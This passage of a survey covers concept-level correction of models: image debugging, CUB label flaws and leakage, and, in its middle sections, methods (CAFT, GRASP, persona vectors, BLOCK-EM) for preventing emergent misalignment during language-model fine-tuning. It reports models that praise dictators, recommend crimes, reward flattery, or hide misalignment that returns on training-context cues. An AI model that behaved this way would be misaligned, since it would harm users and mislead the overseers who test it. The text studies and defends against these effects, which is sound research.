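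Phrases have the opposite weakness, because they are easy to read but may not match what the model detects. *SL-CBM* (2026) replaced a post-hoc bottleneck's concept predictions on CUB with the true values, and the bottleneck's performance got worse. Its scores evidently didn't measure the concepts they were named after. That test concerned parts of birds, however, and CLIP may well be better at detecting a lake than the colour of a nape. If so, the method's detectors work best on the concepts it most needs to detect, since people mostly reject backgrounds.

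### High variance, single classes and mistaken rejections

The post-hoc model's results on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of 16.2 points, so some sessions ended far below the average of 51.9%. Disagreement between participants may explain part of this spread, since two people who judged the same list of phrases agreed only 51.4% of the time. But it can't explain all of it, because the result for the weights alone still varied by 15.8 points between three training runs when the language model was the only judge.

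CBDebug treats a rejected concept as irrelevant to the whole task. Unlike ProtoPDebug, it can't ignore snow when telling dogs from wolves and still use snow as evidence for "winter".

A mistaken rejection also does more harm here than deletion alone would. Suppose a participant rejects a part-prototype for webbed feet because the patches show a lot of water. Ducks whose feet are hidden and the few landbirds whose feet look webbed then get higher weights, and the program pastes webbed feet onto photographs of sparrows still labelled "landbird". The retrained model learns that feet do not indicate the kind of bird, so it also disregards feet detected by part-prototypes that the participant never rejected.

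## Removing unwanted concepts while fine-tuning a language model

CBDebug gives more weight to training images that lack a confound, so the training set must include some. When people *fine-tune* a language model, that is, continue training an existing model on a smaller set of texts, every example may have the unwanted property. Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. It removes chosen concepts from the model's internal representations during training, so that the model can't use them to fit the examples, and it leaves the data unchanged.

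### What a model learns from insecure code

The standard test case is a set of 6,000 programming tasks answered with code that contains security flaws. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model fine-tuned on this code also praises dictators and recommends crimes when asked about unrelated subjects, an effect they called *emergent misalignment* (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). It appeared in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and in 6% of answers to a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) also found it under other conditions, including reinforcement learning.

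Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, attribute the effect to confounding. Every training example combines a task (writing flawed code) with a persona (someone who hides flaws on purpose), so the model cannot learn to separate them. The persona then affects its answers on every subject.

A correction should remove the persona and leave the model able to do the task it was fine-tuned on. Researchers therefore check that the corrected model still writes insecure code, which stands in for a legitimate skill with an unwanted side effect.

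### Projecting a direction out of the activations

At each layer, a language model represents every piece of text as a list of numbers called an *activation*. In the model Nadaf used, the list has 5,120 entries. Many concepts correspond approximately to a direction in the space of possible activations, and an activation that extends further in that direction expresses more of the concept.

CAFT has two versions, which differ in how they find candidate directions. One uses *principal components*. The first principal component is the direction along which a collection of activations varies most, the second is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to the first, and so on. The other version uses a sparse autoencoder, which approximates an activation $h$ as

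$$h\approx b+\sum_k z_k\,d_k$$

where $b$ is a constant, $d_k$ is the direction belonging to unit $k$, and $z_k$ is that unit's activity, which is zero for most units on any given text. Principal components need not match anything a person can name. The units of a sparse autoencoder more often do, but there are far more of them. The smallest autoencoders that Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, worked with have over 60,000.

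A person or a language model then reads sample texts on which a direction is strongly active and makes a concept judgement, deciding whether the direction belongs to the task. For example, a coding model should keep a direction that responds to database queries but lose one that responds to threats and cruelty.

To remove a direction $v$ of length 1, the program subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

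$$h'=h-(h\cdot v)\,v$$

The dot product of the activation $(2,1)$ and the concept direction $v=(0.6,0.8)$ is $2\times0.6+1\times0.8=2$, so the program subtracts $2\times(0.6,0.8)=(1.2,1.6)$ and gets $(0.8,-0.6)$. The dot product of this result and $v$ is $0.48-0.48=0$, so it has no component along $v$. ESCAPE used the same formula to remove "grass" from images. CAFT applies it every time the model processes a text during fine-tuning. Since the next layer never receives the component along $v$, strengthening that component can't reduce the training error.

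### Results on code, medical advice and politics

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compare both versions of CAFT with their own method, GRASP, on a coding model with 32 billion parameters. They ask eight general questions 100 times each and count the misaligned answers among the coherent ones. The task score is the share of code completions with a security flaw.

| Training | Misaligned answers | Task score |
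|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP, three passes through the data | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The model scored 39.9% on the task before fine-tuning, so CAFT with principal components kept about 83% of the improvement from ordinary training while removing seven eighths of the misalignment. The autoencoder version kept slightly more of the improvement but removed less than half of the misalignment. The CAFT figures probably come from the original experiments, because Gilligan-Lee and colleagues report them on only one of their two measures of misalignment. The choice of measure matters because including incoherent answers raises the misalignment rate after ordinary fine-tuning from 4.0% to 59.1%.

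GRASP needs no verdict on any concept. It fine-tunes the model once in the ordinary way and extracts the strongest single pattern from the change in each weight matrix, consisting of an output direction $u$ and an input direction $v$. It then discards that model, starts again, and removes the pattern from every gradient $g$:

$$g\leftarrow g-\langle g,\,uv^\top\rangle\,uv^\top$$

This leaves the model's existing representation of the persona intact but prevents training from strengthening it. The method assumes that the unwanted trait changes the weights in the same way in every example, while the task spreads its changes over many patterns. If the task were simple and the trait weak, the strongest pattern might come from the task instead. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that a person inspect the pattern before removing it, which would again require human judgement about the concept.

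They also tested CAFT-style projection on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using directions that GRASP had found. When the model was trained on bad medical advice, projection reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 1.3%, and GRASP reduced them to 0.5%. In another test, they trained the model on financial advice from Reddit. A language model had classified 70% of the texts as right-leaning and the rest as neutral. Fine-tuning on them raised the probability of a right-leaning answer to unrelated political questions from 0.336 to 0.473. Projection lowered it only to 0.459, and GRASP to 0.397. The financial answers scored 0.99 out of 5 with GRASP and 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning, both below the model's score of 1.69 before fine-tuning.

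### Adding the trait during training

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) proposed *persona vectors*, which start from a trait that a person names, such as "evil". According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a description of the trait in ordinary language is enough to compute its direction automatically. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, describe the steps:

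1. The model answers a set of questions twice, once with instructions to be evil and once with instructions to be helpful.
2. A second language model checks the answers, and the program keeps the questions for which both instructions worked.
3. The program averages the activations over each set of answers and subtracts the helpful average from the evil one. The difference is the persona vector $e$.

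During fine-tuning, the program *adds* the vector to the activations:

$$\tilde h=h+\alpha\,e$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With the activation $(2,1)$, the direction $(0.6,0.8)$ and a strength of 5, the result is $(5,5)$, and the component along the direction rises from 2 to 7. It seems odd to prevent a trait by adding it, but the added vector already supplies the malice that would help the model reproduce the bad examples. Training then has less reason to build the trait into the weights, and the vector itself is absent when people use the model.

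Kaczér and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on four datasets, each with 5,400 examples of insecure code or bad advice. They compared it with another correction, mixing ordinary helpful answers into the training data. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions and to questions from the training domain. A good correction lowers the percentage for general questions and leaves it unchanged for questions from the training domain.

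| Training data | General: no correction | General: persona vector | General: added examples | Domain: no correction | Domain: persona vector | Domain: added examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 51.6 | 51.3 | 52.8 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 22.7 | 3.9 | 21.7 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 51.7 | 29.7 | 52.4 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 16.8 | 6.2 | 18.2 |

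The two methods prevented general misalignment about equally well, reducing it by an average of 96.6% and 94.3%. The added examples preserved the training task on all four datasets, while the persona vector did so only for code. Answers were more coherent with the persona vector. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the pattern was similar in a model with 32 billion parameters.

The persona vector also failed in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts. Without the vector, training a smaller model on school mathematics raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%. With the evil vector added during training, accuracy ended at 66.0% at a strength of 1 and 38.3% at a strength of 5, probably because a model pushed towards evil answers produces few good solutions to learn from. Adding helpful examples did no harm in this setting.

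### The price of correcting through data

The correction through data needed 5% extra examples, or about 270 for a training set of 5,400. Nobody had to write or label them, because Kaczér and colleagues took them from an existing collection of helpful answers. A program chose the ones that an aligned model predicts well and misaligned models predict badly. It scores each example by

$$s=\frac{L_{\text{mis}}-L_{\text{al}}}{L_{\text{al}}+\varepsilon}$$

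where $L_{\text{mis}}$ is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models, $L_{\text{al}}$ is the loss of the aligned model, and $\varepsilon$ keeps very small losses from dominating the ranking. An answer with losses of 1.5 and 1.0 scores about 0.5. The misaligned models came from other domains than the one under correction, so the program didn't need to know the new data in advance.

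A reviewer who judged 20 directions from ten sample texts each would read 200 texts. That is far fewer than 5,400 but not many fewer than 270, and nobody has to read the 270 examples. Here, concept-level supervision therefore lacks the large saving over example-level supervision that it had with chest X-rays. Judging concepts may still be worthwhile when no suitable collection of good examples exists, or when someone wants to know what the correction removes.

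### Choosing features by what they do

A person who reads sample texts can tell when a direction is active, but not whether it causes the misbehaviour. In BLOCK-EM, Ustaomeroglu and Qu replace this reading with experiments. They first fine-tune one model on bad financial advice so that it becomes misaligned, and then select units of a sparse autoencoder in three stages:

1. They compare the original and the misaligned model on 44 prompts and keep the units whose average activity changed most.
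2. They add each unit's direction to the original model to see whether it becomes misaligned, and push the misaligned model the opposite way to see whether it recovers.
3. They vary the strength of the push and rank the units by the largest effect they can produce while the answers stay coherent.

A language model judged all the answers. The procedure selected 20 units to penalise. Penalising random units instead had little or no effect, and penalising the units whose activity changed most brought only a partial improvement. Selecting units by activity alone would therefore have included some that had little to do with the fault.

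BLOCK-EM doesn't delete the selected features. It runs the original model alongside the one in training and adds a penalty when training moves a unit's activity in the harmful direction. For a unit $k$ that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

$$\max\big(0,\ z_k^{\text{new}}-z_k^{\text{original}}\big)^2$$

If the original activity is 1.0, the penalty is 0.25 when training raises it to 1.5 and zero when training lowers it to 0.7. The model can therefore still use the features for whatever it already used them for.

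Units found using financial advice also worked for health, legal, career and other domains, so researchers don't have to repeat the search for every dataset. Averaged over six domains, BLOCK-EM reduced misalignment by 93%, but it also reduced performance on the training task by 4% and increased incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points. At comparable task performance, it prevented more misalignment than persona vectors did. Ustaomeroglu and Qu didn't compare it with CAFT or added examples.

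### Whether a direction means what its label says

*Concept distillation* used named directions to correct image models two years before CAFT, and its experiments show how a label can go wrong. Gupta, Saini and Narayanan (2023), in *Concept Distillation*, define a concept with a small set of images, such as patches of colour, and a contrasting set. A linear classifier separates the activations of the two sets, and the direction $v$ perpendicular to its boundary stands for the concept. Fine-tuning then adds the penalty

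$$L_C=\lvert\cos(\nabla L,\,v)\rvert$$

where $\nabla L$ is the direction in which a change of activation would raise the loss most. If $\nabla L$ is $(2,1)$ and $v$ is $(0.6,0.8)$, the penalty is about 0.89. It is zero if the two are perpendicular, which means that a small change in the concept no longer affects the loss.

Gupta and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. Each digit had its own colour in training, so every zero was red, for example. The biased network could classify these images without separating colour from digit, and its direction for "red" was no closer to plain red patches than to red zeros. They then computed the direction in a *teacher*, a large image model trained on varied photographs, and translated it into the biased network's activations. With the colours reversed at test time, the original network had close to 0% accuracy. The penalty raised accuracy to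 27.0% with the network's own direction and to 41.8% with the teacher's. With a teacher trained only on grey digits, accuracy was 23.6%.

The same experiments compare a concept direction with the pixel penalty of Ross and colleagues. Both methods reached about 99% when the confound was a grey patch at the edge of the image. When the confound was the colour of the digit itself, the pixel penalty stayed at 0.1%, because the confound and the digit occupy the same pixels. Adding more masks would not help with confounds of this kind, but a small set of images that defines the concept can. Gupta and colleagues used 50 to 150 images for each concept.

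In language models, the representation of one concept can also overlap with others. Nadaf computed a "reckless persona" by having a model with 14 billion parameters read the same answers twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as cautious, so the difference in activations reflects what the model was told about the speaker. Nadaf represented the persona by a few directions in each of four domains, and these largely coincided across domains. About 18% of the shared part overlapped with writing style and 10% with topic. The persona also had a cosine of 0.565 with a direction associated with acting as an assistant, so "recklessness" was an incomplete name for it. Removing only the part unrelated to the assistant direction worked just as well, so the overlap with that direction did not explain the result.

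### What else the removal damages

When Nadaf projected these directions out during fine-tuning on bad advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Projecting out the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. This is good independent evidence that removing a concept can prevent emergent misalignment. However, it comes from one researcher and one model, and the random directions may have carried less of the model's activity. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), whom Nadaf cites, also reduced misalignment by projection in two models of other sizes.

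However, the model no longer learned to give the bad advice either. The share of answers that followed the training task fell from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf points out that both measurements depend on the same alignment score, so anything that makes answers more benign also lowers the score for the task. Giving reckless advice may itself be part of the persona, in which case no method could remove the persona and keep all of the reckless advice.

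The results with persona vectors fit this explanation, since insecure code survived the correction much better than bad legal advice did. Other results fit it less well. BLOCK-EM preserved most of the bad advice, and projection in the medical test by Gilligan-Lee and colleagues even brought the answers closer to the training task. Constraining a few features may separate the training task from the unwanted behavior better than removing a whole persona.

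Projection after training did more damage in that medical test. It reduced misaligned answers to 0.3%, but the model refused 65 of the 800 general questions, and its score for following the training task fell from 2.28 to 1.18 out of 5. Nadaf found that projecting the persona out of a model already trained on bad advice removed only about a third of the misalignment. Evidently, it is easier to keep the concept out during training than to remove it afterwards.

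### Activations and weight updates

The effect of the correction also depends on where it is applied. When Nadaf removed the same persona directions from the weight updates instead of the activations, misalignment hardly changed, at 26.6% against 26.7%. GRASP also acts on weight updates, yet it removed all misalignment from the coding model. These results are compatible because GRASP takes its directions from the weight changes themselves, whereas a direction that describes how a concept appears in the activations may reveal little about which weight changes produce it. Nadaf's version also covered only two kinds of weight matrix.

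The persona vectors method reduces an unwanted trait by pushing the model towards it during training. Pushing the model away from the trait can have the opposite effect. According to Nadaf, misalignment rose from 24% to 51% when Drake and Eberstadt tried this. They suggest that training compensates for the push by strengthening the trait, but they ran each version only once.

### How the behaviour returns

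Deleted confounds came back through related concepts in image bottlenecks, and misalignment can return in the same way. With BLOCK-EM, misalignment stayed low during one pass through the data but gradually rose over further passes, even with a strong penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested whether later layers were compensating, but freezing those layers did not prevent the return. They then replaced the activations at the penalised layer with those of the original model, and the misalignment disappeared. The harmful signal was therefore already present at that layer, probably in features outside the original 20. A second search found such features, and penalising both sets kept misalignment lower.

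When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues removed a direction based on labelled answers from the weight updates, misalignment returned, rising from 0.6% after one pass to 3.3% after two. With GRASP's directions, it was 0.0% after both two and three passes. The choice of direction therefore matters at least as much as the length of training, though neither experiment tested a much longer run.

A model can also keep a behaviour that ordinary tests don't reveal. Nadaf edited the persona out of a trained model's weights, then added the persona direction back to its activations in small doses. The edited model became misaligned at the same dose as an unedited one, so the edit had hidden the tendency without making it harder to trigger. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that had been corrected in other ways, such as by later training on harmless data or by instructions that make the bad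 behaviour seem permitted. These models seemed aligned on simple questions but misbehaved when the questions contained cues from the training context. It would be useful to test CAFT and persona vectors with such cues too, because the eight general questions in the usual test contain none.

### Concepts in reward models

Language models can learn unwanted concepts from *preference data* as well as from examples they imitate. In preference data, each prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer. Developers train a *reward model* to give preferred answers higher scores, then train the language model to raise its score. If people happened to prefer answers with bold headings, the reward model can give higher scores to answers with bold headings too.

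*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) adds a concept bottleneck to a reward model, which first predicts properties such as helpfulness and correctness and then derives the preference from them. Labelling every property for every pair of answers is too expensive, so the method requests the labels expected to be most informative. It learned the concepts more efficiently than the comparison methods without losing accuracy on preferences, but people still have to label one example at a time.

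In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) ask users to judge concepts. Their program uses a sparse autoencoder to find features whose activity differs between preferred and rejected answers. It groups related features, and a language model describes each group. A user reads the descriptions with sample texts and decides which concepts the model being fine-tuned shouldn't learn.

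One way to carry out the decision is to subtract a score for the unwanted concept from the reward:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,s(x,y)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $s$ the concept's score and $\lambda$ the strength of the correction. Suppose a flattering answer has a reward of 3.0 and a flattery score of 0.8, while a plain answer has 2.5 and 0.1. With $\lambda=1$, the rewards become 2.2 and 2.4, and the plain answer wins. The same program can instead filter the data, add instructions to the prompt or steer the activations.

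Bhalla and colleagues tested the predictions on Dolci, a public preference dataset, with an 8-billion-parameter model. Features that the program predicted would become more active generally did, and its predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the changes. For predictions about particular kinds of prompt, the figure was 58%, partly because some kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data. The program also flagged that many preferred answers complied with unsafe requests, and the model was less safe after training on Dolci. Someone labelling examples one by one might have accepted each of those preferences without noticing the pattern.

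In a separate test, the researchers planted traits such as overconfidence and an obsession with goblins in 5% of the prompts. Subtracting a score from the reward, steering and added instructions all reduced the traits substantially. Deleting individual words from the training signal worked less reliably for overconfidence and other traits that run through a whole answer. It was among the best methods for removing bold type, emojis and similar formatting, because these appear in a few identifiable places.

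## Concepts that annotators and images do not support: the CUB bird attributes

Correcting a concept works as intended only if the model's score for it measures the feature the concept is named for. There is good reason to doubt this for CUB, the set of bird photographs on which researchers most often test concept bottleneck models. Saralajew and colleagues found that CUB's concept labels often disagree with the photographs, and that models trained on those labels identify far more birds than the labelled concepts seem able to explain.

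### From one person's answers to a table of species

The crowd workers who labelled CUB were not bird experts. They rated their certainty on a four-point scale from "not visible" to "definitely". Only one worker labelled each photograph, so the dataset can't show whether a second person would have given the same answers.

Koh and colleagues took a majority vote on each concept within each species, then kept only the concepts present in at least ten species, which left 112 of the 312. All photographs of a species therefore share the same *species-level labels*, which replace the annotators' original answers, or *per-image labels*.

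In one photograph that Saralajew and colleagues use as an example, the colour of the bird's legs isn't visible, but the species-level labels include it anyway. To match the label, a model has to recognise the species from other features and infer the leg colour from the species.

When Koh and colleagues made corrections at test time, they set any concept that wasn't visible in the photograph to 0, so hidden black legs count as black in training but as not black in a correction. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes a test of this practice on photographs for which a model had predicted every concept correctly. Corrections should have changed nothing, but setting the hidden concepts to 0 raised the error in identifying species to more than seven times its original level.

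### How often the labels conflict

The annotator's label and the species-level label agree on about 82% of image-concept pairs. With 112 concepts, that leaves about 20 conflicts per photograph. In roughly 13, the annotator saw a concept that the species-level label marks as absent, for example because the bird has less common plumage. In the other seven, the annotator did not see a concept that the species-level label marks as present.

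An agreement of 82% is also less impressive than it sounds. Koh and colleagues put the ratio of present to absent labels at about one to nine for the average concept, so someone who marked every concept absent without looking might agree with the species-level labels about as often. Counting only answers marked "definitely" discards 45% of the pairs and raises agreement to just 84%. The annotators' stated doubts therefore explain few of the conflicts, although people can also be wrong when they are certain.

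The standard models predict the species-level labels with about 95% accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model that followed the visible evidence would reach only about 82%, and that the remaining accuracy must come from recognising the species. A model that recognised every species could score 100% by looking up each species' concepts in the table, without detecting any of them. This argument assumes the annotators were right about what each photograph shows. Where they were wrong, the species-level label may describe the photograph better, so an accurate detector could score somewhat above 82%.

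The majority vote also creates a problem for unusual birds. Most black terns in CUB have black underparts, but some have white ones. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure* reports that the model identifies terns with white underparts correctly when it wrongly predicts black underparts, but can get the species wrong when it predicts white. Correcting the colour to white can therefore make the model misidentify the bird.

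### How much the concepts reveal about the species

Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the per-image concept labels, without the photographs, to estimate how many birds a model could identify from the concepts alone. They tried a linear model, a small neural network and a set of decision trees. The neural network did best, identifying 37.5% of the birds. Guessing among the 200 species would identify 0.5%, while papers on bottleneck models commonly report 70% or more.

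In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure*, replacing all the predicted concepts with species-level values reduced the error on CUB to zero. These values come from a table in which each species has its own combination, so a complete set identifies the species. An annotator's answers about one photograph usually don't provide enough information to do this.

Saralajew and colleagues caution that 37.5% is not a strict upper bound. The per-image labels contain mistakes, and a yes-or-no label omits detail that a model could legitimately use. For example, two brown birds may have the same label for wing colour even though one is visibly darker. Scores of 0.9 and 0.6 could help to separate the species and still be about wing colour. The gap between 37.5% and 70% still needs an explanation, but it doesn't prove that the models ignore the concepts.

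### Leakage

One explanation is leakage, where concept scores carry information beyond what the named concepts express. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a model that tells dogs from cats using only the concepts "head" and "tail". Both animals have both parts, so correct concept labels would not distinguish them. But if the score for "head" is usually 0.95 for dogs and 0.85 for cats, the label predictor can use that difference to tell them apart.

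*Mutual information* makes this precise. It is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage about the task as

$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y)$$

where $C_i$ is the true label of concept $i$, $\hat C_i$ is the model's representation of it, and $Y$ is the task label. If half the animals are dogs and half are cats, the true label for "head" is always 1 and carries 0 bits about the species. Scores that are always 0.95 for dogs and 0.85 for cats carry 1 bit, enough to identify every animal. A score can also leak information about another concept, as when the score for "black wings" reveals more about the tail than the true wing colour would. Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose a separate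 measure for each kind.

A model can also pass information to the label predictor outside the concept scores. Saralajew and colleagues tested for this with a *probe*, a simple linear classifier that learns to predict the species from the concept scores alone. If the model predicts the species more accurately than the probe, it may be using information that the scores don't contain.

| Model | Labels used in training | Model's species accuracy | Probe's species accuracy |
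|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | Species-level | 72.6% | 69.0% |
| Concept embeddings | Species-level | 76.9% | 69.7% |
| Ordinary bottleneck | Per-image | 58.2% | 57.2% |
| Concept embeddings | Per-image | 67.5% | 52.2% |

The gap is largest for concept embedding models, which pass a list of numbers for each concept to the label predictor. With per-image labels, their scores leave 15.3 points of accuracy unexplained. A probe that received the lists instead of the scores reached 68.6%, so the lists contained the missing information, which a person reading the scores can't see.

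The ordinary bottleneck has only a small gap, so its scores must carry most of the information about the species. This remains true with per-image labels, where the probe's 57.2% is well above 37.5%, so species-level labels can't be the only source of the extra accuracy.

### Four ways for species information to enter the scores

Saralajew and colleagues identify four design choices that can let species information into the concept scores: basing a score on the whole photograph instead of one part of it, using one set of image features for all the concepts, letting the score grow with the overall strength of those features, and letting training on the species adjust the concept detectors.

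To compare these choices, the researchers trained several versions of one model on species-level labels and fitted a probe to each version's scores. Some versions used an ordinary image network that processes the whole photograph. Others computed each score separately on small square patches and kept the highest value across patches. The largest patches measured 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of the image's area.

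| What each score depends on | Features | Training | Concept accuracy | Probe's species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | Separate | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| Patch of 33 × 33 pixels | Separate | Concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| Patch of 17 × 17 pixels | Separate | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| Patch of 9 × 9 pixels | Separate | Concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| Patch of 33 × 33 pixels | Separate | Concepts and species | 70.6% | 55.0% |
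| Whole photograph | Shared | Concepts only | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Patch of 33 × 33 pixels | Shared | Concepts only | 77.2% | 20.6% |

Restricting the scores to patches had the largest effect. The accuracy of species predictions made from the scores fell from 72% to 43%, while concept accuracy fell by only 5.4 points. Much of the species information evidently came from outside the small area around any one attribute.

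Saralajew and colleagues point out that 43% is close to the 37.5% that the per-image labels support. This match is weak evidence that the remaining information is legitimate, because smaller patches give 32% or 16%, and the same model trained on per-image labels gives 25%. Small patches also make it harder to recognise shapes and patterns that a model may properly use. The researchers acknowledge that changing the image network may affect more than the size of the visible area.

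Training on the species as well as the concepts raised the probe's accuracy at predicting species from the concept scores from 43% to 55%, but lowered concept accuracy by almost 20 points. This casts some doubt on the remedy that Sun and colleagues propose for leakage, which also uses the task label to train the concept detectors. Their model adds up the relevant concept scores for each class using a fixed table, so the label predictor can't learn to exploit small differences in the scores. But the detectors may still learn to recognise the class and raise the scores of all its concepts together.

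The versions with shared features had less species information in their scores and were worse at detecting concepts. Sharing features was therefore less of a problem for species information than expected. These models do not use the strength of the features, so a shared list of features at one location can match several concepts only if the model represents those concepts almost identically.

The effect of feature strength comes from a separate test. An ordinary bottleneck computes the score of concept $i$ as

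$$s_i(x)=\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert g(x)\rVert\cos\theta_i$$

where $g(x)$ is the list of features for image $x$, $w_i$ is the list of weights for the concept, and $\theta_i$ is the angle between them. Doubling the length of $g(x)$ doubles the score of every concept, although the image matches none of them any better. In the model tested, the two lengths explained 99.7% of the variation in the scores. Fixing both lengths reduced species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%, with hardly any change in concept accuracy. The lengths therefore seem to carry species information, but some of the drop may have occurred because a single shared list can't point towards many different concepts at once.

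### Looking for the evidence behind a score

Patches also let researchers check where a score comes from. CUB includes marked points for 15 body parts. For concepts that the model had correctly predicted as present, Saralajew and colleagues checked whether the highest-scoring patch lay within about 34 pixels of the right part. They counted only photographs in which that part was visible.

| Body part | Species-level labels | Per-image labels |
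|---|---|---|
| Head and beak | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With species-level labels, the model relied mostly on the head, even to predict the colour of the wings or belly. Such labels encourage this because anything that identifies the species predicts all of its concepts, and a bird's head is highly distinctive. Per-image labels reduced the bias but did not make the scores precise. A stricter test compared concepts that share a description but belong to different parts, such as a black wing and a black tail. The highest score was closer to the right part in 51.9% of cases with species-level labels and 56.9% with per-image labels, against 50% by chance.

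In another test, which works for models that see the whole photograph, the researchers blurred the body part that a concept refers to and measured how far the concept's score fell. In a concept embedding model, whose scores range from 0 to 1, the average drop was 0.034, compared with 0.017 for a blur in a random place. Blurring the body part also changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. Some of those changes may be due to blurring in general, since the comparison with random blurs covers only the scores. Even so, a person who compared the scores before and after would see almost no reason for the changed predictions.

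The patch model's scores, which range from −1 to 1, fell by 0.437, compared with about 0.08 for random blurs. The scores depend on particular parts of the photograph, but often not the parts that the concepts name. Blurring the head lowered scores for head concepts by 0.755, but blurring other parts lowered scores for their concepts by only 0.135.

### What a person changes by correcting "curved beak"

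Suppose a model's score for "curved beak" rises whenever a bird looks like a species with a curved beak. The label predictor learned from these scores, so it treats a high one as evidence about the bird's whole appearance. When a person sees that the beak is curved and raises the score from 0.1 to 1, they mean to correct only the beak, but the model responds as if the whole bird had looked different. The correction may still help, because beak shape is correlated with species. It is likely to mislead when the bird is unusual, as with the terns that have white underparts.

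Saralajew and colleagues tested whether the scores depend on the evidence a person would check, but they didn't test corrections. Published tests of corrections on CUB can easily miss the problem because they usually take the true values from the species table. Those values describe what is typical of the right species, and the model learned to interpret the scores the same way.

A judgement about a whole concept has the same weakness. If someone tells the model to ignore leg colour, the program removes the leg-colour score, which may depend on the head, but keeps using the other scores that depend on the head. A table with one entry per species and concept would save most of the labelling but make the scores harder to correct.

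### Vague, hidden, mislabelled and missing concepts

The trouble with the CUB concepts has several causes, and each needs a different remedy.

| Fault | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is vague | Some people call a belly red and others call it reddish-brown | Define the colours more clearly or merge them |
| The concept isn't visible | The legs are out of sight | Record "not visible" and leave the value out of training |
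| The label is wrong | An annotator labels the body and tail when only the head is visible | Ask several people |
| The list is incomplete | Two species differ in a feature that no concept describes | Add concepts or let the model use other information |

Asking three people about every photograph would raise the number of questions from about 330,000 to almost a million. It would remove many careless mistakes, but annotators still couldn't see legs that are hidden in the photograph, and for a vague concept the extra answers would mainly measure how much people disagree. A majority vote within a species replaces the answers with one value, which hides whether they differed because annotators were careless, unsure or looking at different plumages.

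*Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) measured how uncertain people are about these concepts. Each of 89 crowd workers labelled all 28 groups of attributes for two photographs, which produced 4,984 answers. For every group, the workers selected the values they found plausible and gave each a probability. About half of the photographs were ones that bottleneck models usually got wrong.

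Most participants' probabilities were reasonably accurate overall, but this was partly because they correctly gave 0% to rare values such as purple. They tended to set small probabilities too low and large ones too high, and 0% and 100% were the most common answers. They seldom chose "buff", a yellowish brown, even when it was right, perhaps because they didn't know the word. One participant gave a confident answer about the shape of a hidden wing. But the researchers judged accuracy against average labels for each species, so someone who correctly described an unusual bird would have seemed wrong.

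The certainty marks in the original dataset are hard to use because they don't record what the annotator was unsure about. An annotator may know that a beak isn't rounded and hesitate only between "dagger-shaped" and "pointed". A program that spreads the doubt over every possible shape discards that knowledge. Collins and colleagues found that the way doubt is spread, and the number chosen to stand for "probably", could greatly change how much corrections helped.

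Some corrections based on the new probabilities changed a wrong species prediction to the right one, and others did the reverse. Training on uncertain labels made models more robust, but only partly. Annotators also take much longer to give probabilities than plain answers, which makes already expensive labels cost more.

### The case for some leakage

Better labels can't make up for missing concepts. In an experiment with artificial data in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure*, correcting every available concept reduced the error to zero when the concept list was complete, but left an error of about 13% when half of the concepts were missing.

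Espinosa Zarlenga argues that most real concept lists are incomplete, so a useful model needs some leakage. If "scales" isn't on the list, a model for classifying animals may be unable to recognise reptiles from the listed concepts. He calls leakage *benign* if it supplies the task information that the concepts lack and if the information about each concept stays in the part of the representation that a correction changes.

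To encourage this, he adds a term to training that measures the error in the task label after every concept has its true value:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{int}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)}\mid C:=c^{(i)})),\,y^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $g(x\mid C:=c)$ is the bottleneck's output for image $x$ after the true concept values $c$ replace the predicted ones, and $f$ predicts the task label from it. Any leaked information outside the corrected values remains available to $f$, and the term rewards the model for combining it with correct concepts.

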